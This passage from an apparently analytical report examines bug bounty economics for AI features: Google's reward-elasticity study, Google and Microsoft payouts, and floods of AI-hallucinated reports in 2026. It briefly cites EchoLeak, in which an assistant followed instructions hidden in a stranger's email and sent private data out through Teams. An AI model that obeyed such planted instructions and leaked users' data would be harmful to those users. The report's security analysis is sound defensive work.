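On these averages, Google's monthly spending rose from about $53,000 to about $202,000, an increase of roughly $11,500 for each additional flaw. That is much more than the average payment, because Google also paid the new rates for flaws that people would have reported at the old ones. If the additional flaws were worth less than $11,500 each, and nothing else had improved, the increase would not have been worth its cost.

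But the mix of flaws improved. Tier 0 flaws went from about one every three months to about three a month. Reports that Google's reviewers marked as exceptional rose from about 4% of the total to 12%, while the share of flaws in Tier 2 halved. The elasticity was 1.34 for exceptional reports and 7.24 for Tier 0, but the second figure is very uncertain because there were so few Tier 0 flaws before the reward increase.

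For flaws that Google rated as highly severe, the elasticity was only 0.24. Severity describes the attack itself, not the tier of the system under attack. Most likely, researchers moved to the systems where Google had raised pay most and took more care over their reports, but did not get much better at finding severe flaws.

After Google raised its rewards, about as many people as before sent it their first report each month, but these newcomers included a small group who found unusually many flaws. Existing participants accounted for most of the increase in high-value flaws. Wang and colleagues think there are two kinds of researcher. Professionals, who treat bounties as income, go where the pay is better. Others report flaws they happen to find while using a product, and a larger reward makes little difference to them.

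It is less certain that the rewards caused the overall increase. The researchers fitted separate trends to the months before and after the change and measured the jump between them in July 2024. They estimated an increase of 13 flaws a month, with a 95% confidence interval from about three fewer to 29 more. This method could miss a gradual effect, because a flaw can take months to find. For Tier 0, the same method gave an increase of about two flaws a month, which would rarely occur by chance.

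Excluding flaws in Google's cloud products, which had made up about 40% of the main bounty's total, also eliminates the overall increase. Publicity around the new cloud bounty may have caused some of the increase. Alternatively, a large grant that Google offered its top researchers in December 2024 may have drawn them away from ordinary bug hunting outside the cloud. The increases in Tier 0 flaws and exceptional reports remain either way.

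The average payment in the comparison bounties also rose, by 76%, even though their reward tables had not changed, presumably because people happened to report more valuable flaws. Some of the 177% rise in the main bounty could have the same explanation.

The study's most important gap for the cost model is that it counts only valid flaws, though Wang and colleagues mention that most reports don't lead to one. If the higher rewards had also attracted thousands of worthless reports, the results would look the same, but Google might have lost money. The researchers also call it a major open question whether Google's own staff and tools would have found the valuable flaws anyway.

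The study gives only indirect evidence about AI features. At the time, Google handled many AI reports through its abuse bounty, one of the two programmes it had left unchanged. The main analysis also ends in 2024 to avoid the spread of AI bug-hunting tools in 2025.

### Earlier estimates

Sridhar and Ng had used a different method and estimated a similar elasticity, between 0.1 and 0.2 at the median. They analysed more than 50,000 valid reports that companies received through HackerOne between August 2014 and January 2020, comparing companies that paid different amounts and controlling for factors such as revenue, industry and programme age. The median programme received four valid reports a month, and their results imply that doubling its bounty would bring in about half a report more each month.

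"Hacking for Good", a paper by Kiran Sridhar and Ming Ng, concluded that most hackers care more about experience, reputation or doing good than about money, so small companies can benefit from a bounty even if they can't pay much. Ng worked for HackerOne, which sells bug bounty services and so has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

Sridhar and Ng thought their estimate was probably too low, because they had no data on how severe each flaw was. Suppose one company pays $500 for easy flaws and another pays $5,000 for very difficult ones. The second may receive fewer reports, so the higher pay would seem to have achieved nothing unless difficulty was measured. This seems to have been a real problem, since in Google's figures the elasticity was low for all flaws together but much higher for exceptional reports. Managers at HackerOne had also told Sridhar and Ng that the best hackers respond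 to price but beginners hardly do.

A vendor setting rewards for AI flaws should therefore care less about how the average researcher responds than about how the few who can build an attack like EchoLeak do. Neither study measured how those few respond to rewards for AI flaws in particular.

Programmes receive fewer reports as they age, because people find the easy flaws first. Sridhar and Ng found that the oldest quarter of programmes received at least 2.5 fewer valid reports a month than the youngest quarter, other things being equal. The decline may be slower if the vendor keeps adding code to the scope, as Google and Microsoft do when they add AI features to their products.

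*The Wolves of Vuln Street*, HackerOne's account of its work with economists and policy researchers at MIT and Harvard, also suggests that a new product is a good place for a bounty. It describes a model of the market for unpatched flaws in which bounties speed up discovery, especially in less mature software. In the same model, price is only one of several influences, and supporting better tools for finding flaws is a more efficient way to deplete attackers' stock of them. HackerOne has a commercial interest in the result about bounties, but less obviously in the one about tools.

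### What Google and Microsoft have paid

Google is the better source of figures for AI because the total of more than $430,000 that Kotsovinos and Flynn reported in October 2025 was for AI-related issues alone. TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* gives a later total of $890,000, including $350,000 from the dedicated AI programme. It also describes an AI hacking event that produced 70 valid reports and paid $400,000 in rewards, or about $5,700 a report. These sums may overlap, so adding them could count some rewards twice.

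Google paid $17.1 million across all its bounties that year, so AI accounted for at most about 5% of the total. It paid $3.7 million for flaws in the Chrome browser. The small share for AI could mean that few people were looking for AI flaws, that Google's rules excluded much of what they found, or that AI features had fewer serious flaws than a browser. Google's AI figures don't separate payouts for an assistant inside Gmail from those for, say, a tool for developers.

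Microsoft's totals are larger but harder to interpret, because none is broken down by whether the flaw involved AI. In the year to June 2026, it paid more than $20 million to 562 researchers for 2,531 valid reports, an average of about $7,900 per report. The largest single award was $200,000, eSecurity Planet reported. Microsoft (2025) gave the previous year's total as $17 million. The total was about $13 million a year between 2020 and 2023, according to a Russian news report, *Microsoft выплатила $20 млн за уязвимости за год* (2026).

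The 2026 edition of Zero Day Quest, Microsoft's hacking contest, drew nearly 700 submissions, uncovered more than 80 high-impact flaws in cloud and AI products, and paid $2.3 million, according to Security.NL's *Microsoft keert 2,3 miljoen dollar uit tijdens Zero Day Quest*. But when Microsoft (2025) announced the contest, it listed its Azure cloud service, business applications and login systems alongside Copilot. SC Media's *Microsoft awards $2.3 million in Zero Day Quest hacking contest* gives examples of the flaws: exposed credentials, servers tricked into making requests, and access to other customers' systems. All of these can occur in cloud services with no AI as well as in AI products.

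If the 80 flaws came from 80 separate submissions, about one in nine submissions reported a high-impact flaw, and others may have been valid but less serious. That is far above the 2% in the invented example. But the contest is a favourable case, because researchers had to qualify for the live event and so had a reputation to protect.

Microsoft paid less than half of the $5 million it had offered. The year before, it paid $1.6 million of a possible $4 million for more than 600 submissions, according to Microsoft's *Zero Day Quest 2025* (2025). In both years, researchers seem to have found too few qualifying flaws to use up the money available.

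ITPro reported that Microsoft's "in scope by default" policy added more than $800,000 to its bounty payments. That is about 4% of the company's total for the year and roughly a quarter of the increase over the previous year. Both this amount and the policy's count of extra reports cover much besides AI.

| Amount | What it paid for | Does it isolate AI? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over $430,000, by October 2025 | AI-related issues at Google | Yes, but not embedded features | Kotsovinos and Flynn |
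| $890,000, a later total | AI-related issues at Google | Yes, but not embedded features | TechRadar |
| $17.1 million in 2025 | All of Google's bounties | No | TechRadar |
| Over $20 million, year to June 2026 | All of Microsoft's bounties | No | eSecurity Planet |
| $2.3 million in 2026 | Zero Day Quest, on cloud and AI | No | Security.NL |
| Over $800,000 | Reports newly eligible under "in scope by default" | No | ITPro |

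All these figures measure spending. To judge whether the spending was worthwhile, an outsider would also need the number of rejected reports, the cost of triage and an estimate of the harm avoided.

### The strain of 2026

In 2026, several software companies and projects decided that public bug reports no longer justified the rewards they offered. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, closed its bounty after dozens of reports that showed no vulnerability, according to ITPro. Seth Larson, who triages security reports for open-source projects, had complained in 2025 of "extremely low-quality, spammy, and LLM-hallucinated security reports". Turso closed its bounty in May 2026, and GitHub cut its public rewards in July.

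Google's pause in October applies only to flaws in the code of its open-source products, such as the programming language Go, so it is narrower than the headlines suggested. Help Net Security reported that earlier submissions were unaffected, and that Google might still accept some reports through its cloud bounty. Google also directed researchers to a separate scheme that pays for security improvements to its open-source projects. Paying for improvements discourages vague claims, because the sender has to do some useful work first.

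Open-source code is unusually exposed to reports that take almost no effort to produce. Anyone can paste the code into a chatbot, ask for a vulnerability and forward the answer without running the program. A maintainer then has to read the code carefully to establish that the described flaw does not exist, and on a small project the same few people have to do all the triage.

Microsoft also received noticeably more reports in the second half of its year, which it attributed to an active research community and wider use of AI, but it paid out a record amount. Evidently some people were using AI to find real flaws. Microsoft's total of 2,531 reports includes only valid ones, so the share that staff rejected could also have risen.

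eSecurity Planet suggests that a flood of simpler, AI-assisted reports helps to explain why the average researcher earned less. That is plausible, but Microsoft had also begun to pay for new kinds of report, and newcomers may have found only one flaw each.

OpenAI raised its rewards in November, a month after Google's pause. Either decision is consistent with the model. A vendor that expects mostly worthless reports should cut its rewards or restrict who can submit reports, while one that expects attackers to find its flaws sooner should be willing to pay more for good reports.

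### Whether AI features have the same problem

A researcher who reports a flaw in Copilot has to demonstrate it on a live service and supply the conversation ID. If a chatbot invented the flaw, staff can look up the ID in Microsoft's records, find no sign of an attack, and quickly reject the report.

These requirements raise the sender's cost and lower the vendor's. Suppose a report now costs $150 to prepare instead of $5, and $200 to triage instead of $400. With the reward and value from the earlier example, the sender needs a 3% chance of success to break even, and the vendor needs 1%. A sender who estimates her chances correctly would therefore submit only reports that, on average, bring in more than they cost the vendor.

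Researchers sometimes misjudge their chances of earning a reward, especially when the product hallucinates a confidential file or the output of a program. A researcher can then have a genuine conversation ID without having found a vulnerability. These reports take a lot of work to check, because an engineer has to find out whether the data was real.

Vendors also have to test an attack repeatedly if it works only some of the time, so they may take longer to dismiss a report about an AI assistant than one about ordinary software. They can automate the tests, but someone has to set them up and judge the results.

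Early evidence from Google is encouraging. About 23 of the roughly 140 AI reports it received in the first year led to product changes. If each of those 23 was worth the hypothetical $25,000 and earned its finder $5,000, Google could have spent almost $3,300 triaging each report it received without losing money. But most of that year fell in 2024, before the surge in AI-written reports.

Better AI agents could remove much of the protection that a live demonstration gives. Anyone with a test account could use agents as the ReLeak team did, and the agents would collect real evidence. The effort needed to produce a report would fall again, although the reports would be more likely to be true.

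The vendor might then receive too many copies of the same true report. Two people who give similar agents the same task may well find the same flaw in the same week. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 reports describe real flaws, but 80 of those repeat a flaw that another researcher reported first. Only 20 are new, so q is 2%, and the vendor in the original example just breaks even. Google complains that duplicates have risen fifteenfold since 2023 across all its programmes, and there is no obvious reason why AI features would be an exception.

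### Vendors' own AI tools

Vendors can run such agents too. Kotsovinos and Flynn say that two of Google's automated projects, Big Sleep and OSS-Fuzz, have found previously unknown flaws in widely used and well-tested software. Google has also built CodeMender, an agent that finds the cause of a flaw and writes a fix. Other agents check the fix for mistakes before a person approves it. Microsoft has its own system for finding flaws, MDASH.

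These tools reduce the value of a bounty if they find flaws that outsiders would have reported. The vendor in the earlier example receives 1,000 reports, 100 of them valid. If its own tools have already found 60 of those flaws, it pays nothing for them, but its staff still have to read the reports. Only 40 findings are new, and the vendor's gain falls from $1.6 million to $400,000. If the tools have already found 80 of the flaws, the vendor breaks even.

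The same tools could also make a bounty cheaper to run. If an AI system that reproduces most attacks and sorts the reports cut the cost of triage from $400 to $100, the break-even share would fall from 2% to 0.5%. The vendor could then afford to read reports that it would otherwise have to turn away. Wang and colleagues say that two important questions for future research are how useful AI is in triage and how much it helps researchers find valuable flaws.

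Tools that examine code are probably a weaker substitute for outside researchers in embedded AI than in other software. CodeMender repairs faults in programs, but in EchoLeak no line of code caused the model to follow instructions in a stranger's email, and the Teams service that forwarded the stolen data worked as Microsoft had designed it to. To find that attack, a tool would have to test the whole assistant with realistic emails and documents and recognise that private data had left the company.

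A vendor can build such a tool, and has advantages outsiders lack, such as the source code and detailed records of what the model read. But the vendor has to decide in advance what the tool should try. Sridhar and Ng give the usual argument for outsiders, that people with different skills and methods find different flaws. This argument is weaker if most outsiders use the same few models, since their agents may try much the same things as the vendor's. It remains strong for someone who notices a route nobody had thought to test and then uses an agent to explore it.
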